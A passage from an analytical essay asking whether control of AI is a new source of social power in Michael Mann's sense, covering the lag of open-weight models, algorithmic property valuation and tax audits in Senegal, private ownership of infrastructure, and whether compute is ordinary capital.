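By about 1000 BC, when alphabetic script and parchment became common, states no longer controlled writing. The new pioneers were peasant traders, village priests and trading peoples such as the Phoenicians, Arameans and Greeks, who lived in loose federations of small states. From then on, their power rivaled that of the despotic empires.

Mann concludes from this that techniques generally spread beyond the organizations that invented them, and that virtually none belongs necessarily to the state or to the rest of society. They can also spread from companies to the state. The Soviet state relied on methods of communication, surveillance and accounting much like those that Western companies had pioneered. The internet, like writing, spread from the state to the rest of society. Jedlička recalls that it began as a Cold War project of the American military research agency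 DARPA, and that people who made fortunes from it later funded laboratories such as OpenAI. AI looks more like the Soviet example so far, since companies built the leading models and governments are now adopting them.

The rule does not specify how long a technique takes to spread, which is a serious gap. Writing took more than two thousand years to spread beyond bureaucracies, and it did not quickly reach even the nearest neighbors. Carugati and Benati's *Writing and the Early State* tests whether writing made states more capable by comparing fifteen states in southern Mesopotamia, which adopted writing around 3350 BC, with fifteen in the north, where full writing did not develop, between 3500 and 2900 BC. The comparison is difficult because climate shocks that held back northern cities also turned southern marshes into productive farmland. It will be similarly difficult to tell whether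 AI caused the success of its first users, because they were already rich and well organized.

### What a technique cannot supply

In *The Machinery of Power*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2021) call AI a "general-purpose power technology". Economists use "general-purpose technology" for a technology that changes many sectors of the economy. Shevlane and Dafoe adapt the idea to tools that change how people exercise power in many settings. Writing, computers, cameras and even walls, doors and locks belong in the same class.

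Their account uses the political scientist Robert Dahl's definition of power, which is close to Mann's. If A wants to change what B does, A has four main ways to do it:

- restriction, which makes an action difficult or impossible;
- incentives, which reward or punish it;
- instruction, which tells B what to do and assumes that B will comply;
- persuasion, which changes what B wants or believes.

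All four require A to collect data about B, process it to decide on a response, and act. AI mainly improves the processing. It can interpret images, speech and ordinary text, recognize individuals, judge behavior against loosely worded standards, and predict how someone will react to different approaches.

Shevlane and Dafoe use the example of a speed camera, but a parking rule shows AI's contribution more clearly. Suppose a city bans stopping on a street except to load or unload goods. A camera films a van, and software reads the license plate and decides whether the driver is loading or unloading. If not, the system finds the owner in the vehicle register and mails a fine. Ordinary computers could always compare a speed with a limit, but deciding whether a driver is unloading used to require a parking warden.

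A resident who is tired of the vans could use the same camera and model to establish just as well that the driver was having lunch, but couldn't fine anyone. The city can, because the law authorizes the fine, the register lists the owner's address and a court will enforce an unpaid bill. Shevlane and Dafoe call such things background power resources, which include money, legal authority, social status and the "platform power" that technology companies get from having many users. A supermarket that ran the system in its own parking lot would rely on its property rights, and a militia would rely on its guns. The kind of power depends on who is using the model, even though the model is the same each time.

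AI can become widely available without distributing power more widely. A resident and a city may have equally good software, but only the city becomes more powerful. Shevlane and Dafoe expect AI to strengthen existing authority in many areas, because states and large firms have the most background resources and the best access to data about people.

A technique can still shift a great deal of power. The United States took seven years to tabulate its 1880 census. With punched-card machines, it took two years to tabulate the more complicated 1890 census, and governments began to ask questions that had been too laborious to process. The telegraph moved decisions from diplomats and naval captains abroad to their capitals. Until then, these officials had wide discretion because their governments couldn't reach them. After the cable arrived, an American admiral complained that an officer in Asia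 had become "a damned errand boy at the end of a telegraph wire". But the navy and the government remained the same organizations. Large effects on power are therefore poor evidence that control of AI is a fifth source.

New organizations are not sufficient evidence of a fifth source of power either. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that once a company could direct drivers cheaply and in detail, it had a reason to do so, and Uber soon had a very large international fleet. That technique made Uber possible, but the company makes its money in an ordinary way, by selling rides.

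The account fits less well where an attacker needs few background resources. Breaking into a computer, for example, takes no legal authority. The research group Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models* reports that the model GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before the fixes reached users, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack. In such a case, AI supplies most of what the attacker needs. But GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model, so its developer, the Chinese company Z.ai, can't keep this ability to itself. To support the case for a fifth source of power, a capability would have to require very little besides the model and be hard for others to get.

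### Comparisons with electricity, markets and bureaucracies

Electricity is an example of a technique that everyone adopted but some could do more with. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) studied how armed forces began using it in the late nineteenth century. Militaries used it for wireless telegraphy, searchlights, submarine propulsion and aiming guns, and it took decades to spread through their branches. Much of the benefit was indirect, because electrified factories could produce more weapons.

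Ding and Dafoe disagree with political scientists who expected technologies of this sort to narrow the gap between strong and weak militaries, on the grounds that private firms develop them and the fixed costs are fairly low. Russia was the first to use electronic countermeasures in combat, in 1904, but its weak electrical industry kept it from taking full advantage of electrification. Its electricity production per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. This is a useful correction to Mann's rule, because a technique can be available to everyone and still favor a few. But it does little to help the case for a fifth source, because Britain's advantage came from its engineers, factories and power stations, which Mann would count as economic power.

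Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, also compare AI with electricity. By "normal" they mean that AI's effects will depend on how people and institutions adopt it, and that it is a mistake to treat it as something like a separate species. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word does not imply that AI is a minor invention. *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), which reproduces a talk Narayanan gave at a machine learning conference in July 2026, divides the process into four stages. Developers improve the models, companies build products on them, early users experiment, and organizations reorganize around what the products can do. Narayanan expects the last stage to take decades and thinks it has hardly begun.

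When factory owners first replaced steam with electric power, they kept the old shafts and belts and gained little. The large gains came about forty years later, after owners had given machines their own motors, rearranged the factory floor and changed how they trained and hired workers. Narayanan remarks that reorganizing factories was never the electric utility's job, and that reorganizing work is not a job for AI companies alone. If so, much of the power AI creates will go to the people who run hospitals, factories and ministries, because they decide how to use it. AI developers, like electric utilities, can grow rich without running their customers' businesses.

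Narayanan also has evidence that agents can't yet replace many of the people in those organizations. His team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. An agent with 70 percent accuracy may always succeed at the same 70 percent of tasks, or it may fail unpredictably at any of them. A manager can safely hand work to the first agent but not to the second. As long as agents remain this unreliable, leaders will still need many of the workers and officials whom AI is supposed to replace.

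The comparison with electricity is limited, however, because a developer can use its own model without waiting for hospitals or other organizations to change. Some work, such as looking for software vulnerabilities, also requires little reorganization.

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) argues that large models belong with writing and print, and with institutions such as markets, bureaucracies and representative democracy. All of these condense more information than any person could handle into a form that people can use. A price lets a buyer ignore how a product was made, and a government category lets an official deal with millions of strangers. A model condenses what people have written, so someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants.

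This comparison is awkward for the view that AI is only a technique. Writing and print are techniques by Mann's standard, but markets are one of the main ways economic power organizes people. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), which develops the argument, describes AI as "a systematic means of reorganizing social relationships among human beings". This is fairly close to what Mann requires of a source of social power.

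The example of bureaucracy suggests why control of AI is not a separate source of power. Few inventions have reorganized human relationships more thoroughly, but churches, companies, armies and states all have bureaucracies, so Mann has no reason to list bureaucratic power separately. Markets don't support the case for a fifth source either, because nobody controls a market the way a developer controls a model. Farrell and colleagues worry that centralized ownership of the models could let owners take the benefits of efficiency at other people's expense, but that would be a familiar kind of economic power.

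### How quickly AI has spread

If AI is a technique like writing, organizations other than the leading developers should be able to get comparable models. Open-weight models are a good test of this, because a developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer refuse anyone access to it. Most estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones come from Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index of capability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) makes a similar comparison using a different index. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government institute's results on computer security.

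| Published | What the comparison covers | Lag of the best open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General capability since January 2023 | about 3 months | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | General capability since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| June 2026 | General capability of one model, GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months | yaroslavvb |
| August 2026 | Computer security | 4 to 7 months | Semafor |
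| September 2026 | Furniture assembly from photographs | about 7 months | Epoch AI |
| October 2026 | Computer security | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

The estimated lag between open and closed models depends partly on what counts as catching up. In its May estimate, Epoch AI counted an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model scored higher in at least five percent of refits of its index, each using a random resample of the benchmark scores. If the open model's estimated score has to be higher, the lag rises from four months to six. At any one time, open models trailed closed ones by eight points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, so the gap may feel larger to a user than "four months behind" suggests.

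Public benchmarks probably also understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests whose questions are secret. Epoch AI thinks the developers of open models may be working harder to raise their scores on the public tests. Even the longest of these estimates is less than a year, whereas writing took two millennia to spread.

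Prices have also fallen quickly. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. On one test of PhD-level science, a score of 75 percent cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than eighteen months later, a much steeper fall than the average. Epoch AI also found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the leading models within a year.

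The evidence on cost counts strongly against a fifth source of power in routine administration, but much less in espionage, war or financial trading. A city that wants to enforce its parking rule needs a model that can recognize a driver unloading a van. Once such a model is cheap, it makes no difference to the city that a laboratory has a better one. In a contest, however, last year's model may be nearly useless, because an intruder needs to be better than the defender.

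Companies already use open models that have not caught up with the leading ones. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees issued a report on American firms that use Chinese models with downloadable weights (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*). These firms include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The models appeal to companies because they are cheap and easy to customize, and they perform well. The chairs called the trend a security risk and wanted to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

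Their alarm is good evidence that AI spreads across borders despite political rivalry. But the chairs also warned that removing the models later would take years. A company that can download any model may still find it hard to replace the one it built its products on, which gives that model's developer some influence if the company wants updates.

### Models that laboratories keep for themselves

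All these estimates compare open models with closed models that outsiders can test. Epoch AI cautions that leading laboratories do not always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Its data for May 2026 include a mathematical research system that Google DeepMind had announced but not released. If a laboratory uses a model privately for six months before releasing it, and open models match it four months after that, the laboratory has had a ten-month lead. Partial release has a similar effect on those without access. The June 2026 restrictions, for example, left Anthropic's Mythos 5 available only to approved American organizations.

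Open models also depend on companies' willingness to publish them. Meta published the weights of its Llama 2 models in 2023 but offered Muse Spark, released in April 2026, only through its own service. The Chinese company Alibaba published a leading model in July 2025 but kept Qwen 3.6 Plus closed the following spring. For now, other publishers, including Moonshot AI and Z.ai, have filled the gap. One good publisher is enough to keep open models from lagging far behind, but a handful of decisions by companies or governments could end that. Writing was harder to withdraw, because a scribe who left the palace kept the skill.

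AI that does AI research might widen the lead. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 458*, suggests that developers may soon build a system able to create its own successor, and that this could start recursive self-improvement. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he is well informed but not neutral. A laboratory that reached this point first could use its best model to develop the next one before anyone outside had seen either. A rival with an older model would do the same research more slowly and fall further behind in each round.

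The lag in months might not reveal this. If the leading models improved twice as fast and open models stayed four months behind, the difference in capability would roughly double. A hint of the problem appeared in June 2026. By yaroslavvb's measure, the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 and matched a closed model from only 3.4 months earlier, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60.

Narayanan has become more cautious about recursive self-improvement. In earlier remarks that O'Reilly quotes, he did not expect it to be an exception to the slow spread of new technology. By July 2026 he qualified his defense of his framework with the words "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and AI as Normal Technology gives recursive self-improvement as the example of such a discontinuity. He still doubts that success in the laboratory would transform everything else. New medical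 treatments, for instance, need clinical trials that can take 10 to 15 years, however clever the designer of the drug. This argument is persuasive for medicine but less reassuring about power, because people can break into networks or influence what others read without going through such trials.

### What a lag of months or years would mean

If the lag stays at months, a developer that refuses a customer or a government can usually only delay it. The refused party can get a comparable model within a year or so, and the developer's leverage shrinks as that date approaches. The results of most uses of AI would then depend on money, law and organization, as with the parking rule. Supporters of a fifth source could reply that a few months is long enough to win a battle or corner a market. That may be true, but the winner keeps territory or money afterward, and Mann's list already covers both.

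If competing systems lagged several years behind, a customer or ministry that a developer refused could not get a comparable system elsewhere. That would remove the best empirical argument for treating AI as a technique like any other.

Exclusive control of AI would not be enough to establish a fifth source of social power. Mesopotamian bureaucracies kept writing largely to themselves for about two thousand years, and Mann still treats writing as a technique. The scribes had a scarce skill that their rulers needed, but they worked inside the state and their skill strengthened it. AI developers start from a better position because they are private companies with their own staff and investors. To avoid ending up like the scribes, they would have to keep their lead and their independence from the governments that want to use AI.

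## AI as an extension of the state's administrative reach

Mesopotamian scribes increased their rulers' infrastructural power, the capacity to carry out decisions throughout a territory, without becoming a separate power themselves. AI may also strengthen modern states without becoming a separate source of power. On this view, its main political effect is to let governments assess, check and enforce far more than before.

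### Mann's four kinds of state

Mann combined infrastructural power with despotic power, which is rulers' freedom to act without routine negotiation, to define four ideal types of state. Real states only approximate these types.

| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| **Low despotic power** | Feudal (medieval Europe) | Bureaucratic (modern capitalist democracies) |
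| **High despotic power** | Imperial (Akkad, Egypt, Rome) | Authoritarian (Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union) |

A feudal state governed largely through infrastructure that independent magnates, clergy and towns controlled and provided by contract. An imperial state had its own officials but needed other powerful groups to reach most of the population. A bureaucratic state can enforce its decisions everywhere, but groups outside it control those decisions. In an authoritarian state, those groups cannot escape the state, so they compete for control of its chain of command.

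Mann found that infrastructural power has grown over the long run, while despotic power has gone up and down without a trend. He gave four examples of techniques behind the growth, and AI could extend each of them:

- Division of labor. An army that coordinated separate infantry, cavalry and artillery would normally beat one that mixed them up. AI agents could divide up a benefit claim in a similar way, with one checking identity and another income.
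- Literacy, which lets a state send the same message everywhere and keep legal records. Someone still had to find and read the records. Joyce and Mukerji (2017), in *The state of things*, describe how the librarian of Louis XIV's minister Colbert used documents from Charlemagne's time to argue that the French Church had usurped political power. A language model could search such an archive much faster.
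- Coinage, weights and measures, which let people trade under a state guarantee of value. AI can estimate the value of things that have no recorded price.
- Fast communication and transport. Roads and telegraphs carried orders outward. AI could also answer people, so that someone in a remote village could settle a question about a form without traveling to an office.

### How Senegal valued houses with and without officials

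Property tax in Dakar, the capital of Senegal, illustrates what AI can and cannot replace. The tax is a percentage of the annual rent a property earns or could earn. The tax administration has no reliable record of rents because most rental agreements are informal. The city also has no systematic addresses. Traditionally, an official visited the house, talked to whoever was there and wrote down a figure. The treasury, a separate administration, then delivered the bill and collected the money.

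Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026), in *Discretion versus algorithms*, compared two ways of valuing properties during the country's first digital property tax census, which ran from June 2021 to April 2023. They randomly divided 94 neighborhoods, with more than 41,600 properties, into two groups. In one group, officials valued properties by their own judgment. In the other, officials recorded each building's features, and a hybrid algorithm combined these with satellite data to predict the rent. The researchers also valued the second group with a remote algorithm that used only location and built area, with no input from officials. They used certified real estate assessors' valuations of 2,289 properties as the benchmark.

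Suppose a landlord's house could rent for 5 million CFA francs a year. At the legal rate of 8.6 percent, the landlord owes 430,000 francs. If an official guesses that the rent is 1 million, the bill is only 86,000 francs, or 1.7 percent of the true rental value. Knebelmann and colleagues found this same 1.7 percent rate under the old method for the most valuable fifth of properties, while the least valuable fifth faced a rate of 3.8 percent. The remote algorithm raised the rate for the most valuable fifth to 6.6 percent, which would make this landlord's bill 330,000 francs.

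Across all properties, the hybrid algorithm reduced the gap between official and market values by 45 percent, and the remote algorithm reduced it by 56 percent. The hybrid did worse because officials entered some building features incorrectly.

The remote algorithm lets the state value a house without sending an official, questioning the occupant or relying on an official's impression of the house. Those impressions were less informative than one might expect. When officials valued houses from photographs and had nothing to gain from the result, they still undervalued the expensive ones, as they did in the field. They also valued the same house 31 percent lower when told that the owner was retired.

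The state still needs other people. Assessors supplied the 4,916 valuations that the researchers used to calibrate the algorithms, treasury staff have to deliver the bills, and owners have to pay them. Officials were also less likely than the algorithm to overvalue the cheapest properties. Knebelmann and colleagues suggest that the government leave the cheapest fifth of properties to officials if it wants to avoid such mistakes.

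The algorithm that Knebelmann and colleagues designed has two inputs and is far less advanced than the most capable AI systems. They developed it with the tax administration and international practitioners, without depending on a leading AI laboratory. Any government with satellite images and a few thousand reliable examples may therefore be able to gain much of the administrative reach that AI could give states.

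In Senegal, a risk-scoring algorithm did much worse than tax inspectors at choosing whom to audit. In an experiment reported in *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025), inspectors chose half of the year's audits and the algorithm chose the other half. The algorithm's audits detected 47 percent less evasion and were 17 percentage points less likely to take place. They were also less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption. The researchers estimate that even a machine-learning algorithm would have detected only moderately more evasion than the risk scores did.

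Bachas and colleagues attribute the result to the inspectors' expertise, the complexity of the task and the limits of the data. Knebelmann and colleagues also point out that assessors can say what a house is worth, whereas before the audits nobody knew how much tax people had evaded, so the designers of the risk score could not calibrate it against actual evasion. AI probably extends a state's reach most easily where the state can find out the right answer for a sample of cases. Newer models can read contracts and accounts, though, so the inspectors' advantage may not last.

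### Why better information is not enough

Soifer (2008), in *State Infrastructural Power*, distinguishes three aspects of infrastructural power: the capabilities of the central state, the reach of its institutions through territory and society, and its effects on society. As a simple model, he multiplies them:

State infrastructural power = capabilities × spatial reach × effects on society

A state that scores zero on any of the three has no infrastructural power, however well it does on the others. In Dakar, the remote algorithm raised assessed tax by 68 percent, which is a gain in capability. But Knebelmann and colleagues estimate that only 15 percent of owners in the study areas were on the tax register before the program, and only 9 percent paid. Even a perfect valuation has no effect on an owner who never receives the bill or ignores it. Tax paid per franc spent on assessment rose from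 8.5 to 35 francs, but some of that improvement may simply reflect cheaper assessment.

Soifer also criticizes the common assumption that a state that can tax can also coerce. The results from Senegal are therefore weak evidence about policing or surveillance, where mistakes and resistance take other forms.

AI also makes infrastructural power harder to measure. Brambor, Goenaga and colleagues (2016) consider information the most important resource a state uses to carry out its policies. They measure a state's ability to handle information by checking whether it has a national census, a permanent statistical agency and statistical yearbooks. A government that bought valuations of every house from a company would score no higher on this measure, although it would know much more about its territory. It might lose that knowledge when the contract ended.

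### Whether AI weakens the limits on rulers

The need for officials and public cooperation has often limited what infrastructurally strong states could do. If AI removes that need, a state could move from Mann's bureaucratic type to his authoritarian one.

Mann describes two phases in the growth of despotism. Groups in society first give resources to a central state because centralization is useful to them, for example in organizing defense. Then they lose control of that state. AI helps with the first phase by making central administration more useful. But a democracy would become authoritarian only if voters, courts and businesses also lost control of that administration.

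In agrarian societies, rulers had trouble keeping what they gained. They gave land to their lieutenants and offices to their officials, who gradually turned these into private property. AI could prevent some of this, because a model used to appraise houses has no land or office to turn into private property. But rulers also lost control of techniques such as writing, and AI spreads much faster than writing did.

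In Western Europe, the growth of the state also strengthened groups outside it, especially property owners. Mann thinks this is why attempts at absolute rule failed there in the long run. AI might have the same effect if groups outside the state can use it as effectively as officials can. Large companies probably can, but someone appealing an automated refusal of benefits is in a much weaker position, even with a good chatbot.

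In 1984, Mann described capitalist democracies as strong in relation to individuals and weaker groups but feeble in relation to dominant ones. AI seems more likely to widen that gap than to free elected governments from the influence of big business.

Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Democracy Dies in Data Centers* is more pessimistic. It predicts that AI will not only help authoritarians watch people but also isolate, divide, distract and deceive citizens, and impoverish many of them by replacing their labor. If so, society would lose control of the state partly because people had become less able to organize. This is still a forecast, but it describes a more plausible route to the authoritarian cell than better administration alone.

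In a survey in Senegal with hypothetical tax bills, Knebelmann and colleagues found that people were about as willing to pay when an algorithm had set the value as when an official had. The officials also supported using the algorithm. So a government might be able to remove officials' discretion without much opposition.

The audit experiment is more reassuring about limits on the state, because the state still depended on inspectors to carry out the audits the algorithm selected. Many of those audits never happened, perhaps because inspectors resisted the algorithm's choices or because the cases were impractical.

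Joyce and Mukerji similarly argue that the experts who fly fighter jets, teach or run the national archive know how to get things done, and that the way they build and change the state's infrastructure limits what is politically possible. Automating the work of a ministry's clerks would shift some of this influence to the engineers who maintain its models. The limit would largely disappear only if AI replaced nearly all of these people, as the argument for a fifth source assumes.

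Even then, Mann's table already includes such a state. Its citizens would be much worse off, but its rulers would still exercise political power over a territory. The trade-off he saw in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union between despotism and mobilizing people would need revision, however, because rulers with AI might not need to mobilize as many people.

### When companies own the infrastructure

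Mann wrote that a state coordinates society "through its own infrastructure", but private companies own much of the infrastructure of AI. *Infrastructural Power and the State in the Age of Geoeconomic Competition* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of Social Theory*, calls for a reevaluation of Mann's concept. Private ownership matters a great deal in geoeconomic competition, the rivalry that states pursue by economic means, because a government may depend on companies that answer to a rival state.

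Stokols and Kollar (2025), in *Extended state infrastructure power in an age of networked competition*, use Thailand and Taiwan to argue that a state's infrastructural power depends on key domestic firms. *Infrastructural Ordering* (2026) goes further, concluding that the operators of infrastructures take part in governing the world. It defines infrastructures as systems that others must rely on to act, and includes the models of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as well as Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services.

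That conclusion depends on how hard an operator is to replace. In Dakar, a French space agency program supplied satellite images, and the researchers helped develop the software. An image supplier cannot easily change anyone's tax bill, and a government might get similar images elsewhere. A company that ran the valuation model on its own servers would have more influence, because it could alter the values or switch off the service.

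A state that rented an AI service would resemble Mann's feudal state in one respect, since it would govern through infrastructure that others controlled and provided by contract. It could reach far more people than a medieval king could, but partly on the supplier's terms. Anthropic's legal conflict with the Pentagon over how the military may use its models shows that suppliers try to set terms.

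The dependence may be mutual. Engelsberg Ideas' *Infrastructure power* argues that controlling a network also constrains the controller, who has to be deeply embedded in it. Its example is an ordinary software update by CrowdStrike in July 2024, which paralyzed networks worldwide and caused more than $5 billion in losses. The incident is better evidence of how much customers depend on a supplier than of limits on the supplier.

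Governments also have ways to regain control. *Infrastructural power*, an article on state control of the internet, lists six: paying for new connections that bypass a point of control, adding a layer that neutralizes it, breaking it up, diversifying its governance, hijacking it, and creating smaller local alternatives. A government could, for example, screen a foreign AI model's outputs, break up a dominant supplier, or run its own small model. Running its own model would be easy for valuing houses but much harder where the government needs the best model available.

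Private ownership therefore mostly requires an account of the state that no longer assumes a state owns the infrastructure it governs through. Soifer mentions the possibility that insurgents have infrastructural power, so it may not belong to states alone. The magnates who provided infrastructure to feudal kings also did not add another source to Mann's list. A company that rents software to a tax office has economic power, and if it took over taxation in a territory, it would be acting as a state.

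Mann's categories would fit less well if one company valued property for many governments and changed the results against their wishes, and if none of those governments could replace it. The company would then decide how much tax people owed in dozens of countries without governing any of them.

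## Whether compute and data centers are ordinary capital

A company that valued property for dozens of governments would need data centers. Companies buy data centers to make money, much as they buy ships or oil refineries. If control of advanced AI is just ownership of enough data centers, it is economic power, which is already one of Mann's four sources. Supporters of a fifth source therefore need to show that compute differs from other capital in a way that matters for power.

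### The case that it is ordinary capital

The owners of compute pay for it in familiar ways, but on an enormous scale. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) shows that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent over $210 billion on capital goods in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. For the whole year, Amazon plans to spend $220 billion, Google up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, accounts for up to another $88 billion, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The total is up to about $828 billion, compared with the roughly $1 trillion that the United States is spending on defense this fiscal year. Not all of this money goes to AI, and the figures don't show whether spending on this scale also buys the best models.

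The companies used to pay for data centers out of their earnings. In January 2026, *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees) predicted that they would have to turn to debt, and they have. In the third quarter, every company in Quiroz-Gutierrez's count except Microsoft spent more on buildings and equipment than its operations brought in. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank of England expects large technology firms to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year. That is about 8 percent of all borrowing by companies with good credit ratings.

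Meta put its $27 billion Hyperion campus in Louisiana into a joint venture with the asset manager Blue Owl. The joint venture owes the debt and leases the campus back to Meta, so the cost does not appear in Meta's capital spending, according to *The economics of the AI boom*. Other companies use data centers as collateral for loans, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes. Lenders normally accept collateral only if they could sell it or rent it out. Owners also insure data centers, and local governments tax them.

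The chips lose their value quickly. In early 2022, Nvidia sold its A100 chip for about $12,000. Its successor, the H100, came out later that year with roughly three times the computing power at about twice the price. By Epoch AI's estimates, Nvidia's sales of the A100 fell from about 226,000 in the second quarter of 2022 to about 15,000 in the last quarter of 2023. Good farmland could support the family that owned it for generations, but a company that stops buying chips falls behind within a few years. To keep buying them, it needs a steady supply of money from customers, shareholders or lenders.

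The best evidence that compute is ordinary capital is that its owners rent it to their competitors in AI. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of SpaceX's Colossus 1, the largest AI data center in the world when it opened in 2024, although SpaceX develops models that compete with Anthropic's. Google also rents compute to Anthropic, although Google DeepMind is one of Anthropic's main competitors. An owner who valued compute chiefly as a way to control AI would be unlikely to rent it to a rival. Meta and Google also use much of their compute to choose advertisements and recommend posts, because doing so is very profitable.

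### Who owns compute and who uses it

Ownership of AI compute is concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Stead and Hobbs attribute over two-thirds to Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone, presumably because they count capacity differently. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google is the largest owner, with around a quarter of the compute chip makers have sold since 2022.

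But the biggest owners and the leading developers are often different companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five developers were using in December 2025, measured in H100 chip equivalents.

| Developer | Compute in use (best estimate) | 90 percent range | Main supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
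| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Google, its parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Meta, its parent company |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | SpaceX, its parent company |

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies with the most control over advanced AI, own very little of the computing infrastructure they use. They mainly rent it, and this has not stopped them from growing. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

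The world's supply is also growing fast, though growth has slowed. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the computing power of newly sold AI chips at about 2.5 times the previous year's level in each year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. The number of AI agents that the world's chips can run grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, largely because newer chips are better suited to running agents. The largest site that Epoch AI tracks is in New Carlisle, where Amazon runs it for Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the site's computers could draw about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026. The city of San Diego, by comparison, uses about 800 megawatts on average.

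A few chip makers supply the owners. Nvidia's chips provide over 60 percent of total compute, and Google and Amazon designed much of the rest for themselves. Nvidia cannot choose its customers freely, however, because four or five of them provide about half of its data center revenue, according to Epoch AI. Google depends on Nvidia the least, since its own chips provide about three quarters of its compute. Broadcom, which supplies those chips, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, about 65 percent more than in the previous quarter.

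This concentration is not unusual for an expensive industry. Two companies make most of the world's large passenger jets, and sociologists do not treat aviation as a separate source of power. Concentration would matter more if a developer that lost its supplier could not find another. In May 2026, Epoch AI concluded that most AI compute probably does not go to the leading laboratories. A rejected developer could therefore, in principle, outbid others for a large pool of hardware, although long contracts and full data centers would slow it down. Epoch AI also expects that the top laboratories may take a much larger share within a few years, which would make a supplier's refusal harder to get around.

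### The case that it is a new material basis of power

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper mainly about national security, calls AI chips "the currency of economic power". It argues that a country's influence used to depend on its wealth and population, and that AI changes this by "effectively turning capital into labor". A country with many chips and capable models would have the equivalent of a large skilled workforce, whatever its population.

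Currency is a poor comparison for compute. People hold money because it keeps its value and everyone accepts it, while chips age quickly and do nothing without electricity and a good model. A government's stockpile of chips would be worth little after ten years. The argument that compute can replace labor is much stronger. Looms replaced only weavers, but data centers running capable agents could replace clerks, programmers, translators and analysts at the same time, and those people could not all move into each other's jobs.

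Compute can also move between tasks much faster than other equipment. Carvalho recalls that Henry Ford switched from making cars to making bombers during the Second World War. That took new machine tools, new parts and a great deal of training. The owner of a data center can switch it from drafting contracts to looking for software vulnerabilities on the same day, without new equipment, if they have a model that does both well. Money is just as flexible, but someone with money still has to find skilled people and persuade them to take the job. Until now, little capital has been both this flexible and able to do the work itself.

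A further argument is that the owners of compute decide who can use advanced AI. Open-weight models only partly weaken this control. Anyone may download a model as large as Kimi K3, but running it takes far more memory than an ordinary home computer has, so most people who want to use it will have to go to somebody with a data center. They can choose between data centers, though, which they can't do with a closed model.

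Hendrycks and colleagues discuss this under economic power and treat military dominance separately. So even on their account, chips change the basis of economic power but don't create a new kind of power. Similarly, Mann didn't add a source of power to his list to account for factories replacing land as the main basis of wealth in much of Europe.

### What happens to labor's share of income

Economists have a simple formula for what happens when capital becomes better at replacing labor:

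Y = (aK^r + (1−a)L^r)^(1/r)

Y is output, K is capital, L is labor and a is the weight of capital in production. The number r determines how easily capital can replace labor, which economists usually express as the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1−r). An elasticity above 1 means firms can replace people with machines fairly easily, while one below 1 means firms need people to work with the machines.

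If competition leads firms to pay capital and labor what one more unit of each would add to output, labor's share of income is

(1−a)L^r / (aK^r + (1−a)L^r)

Suppose a is 0.4, labor stays at 1, and capital grows from 1 to 100 because companies keep building data centers. With an elasticity of 2, r is 0.5 and K^r rises to 10, so labor's share falls to 0.6 / (4 + 0.6), or about 13 percent. With an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and K^r falls to 0.01, so labor's share rises to 0.6 / (0.004 + 0.6), or about 99 percent.

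The same formula gives the output that would remain if everybody stopped working, which is a rough measure of how much a general strike would hurt.

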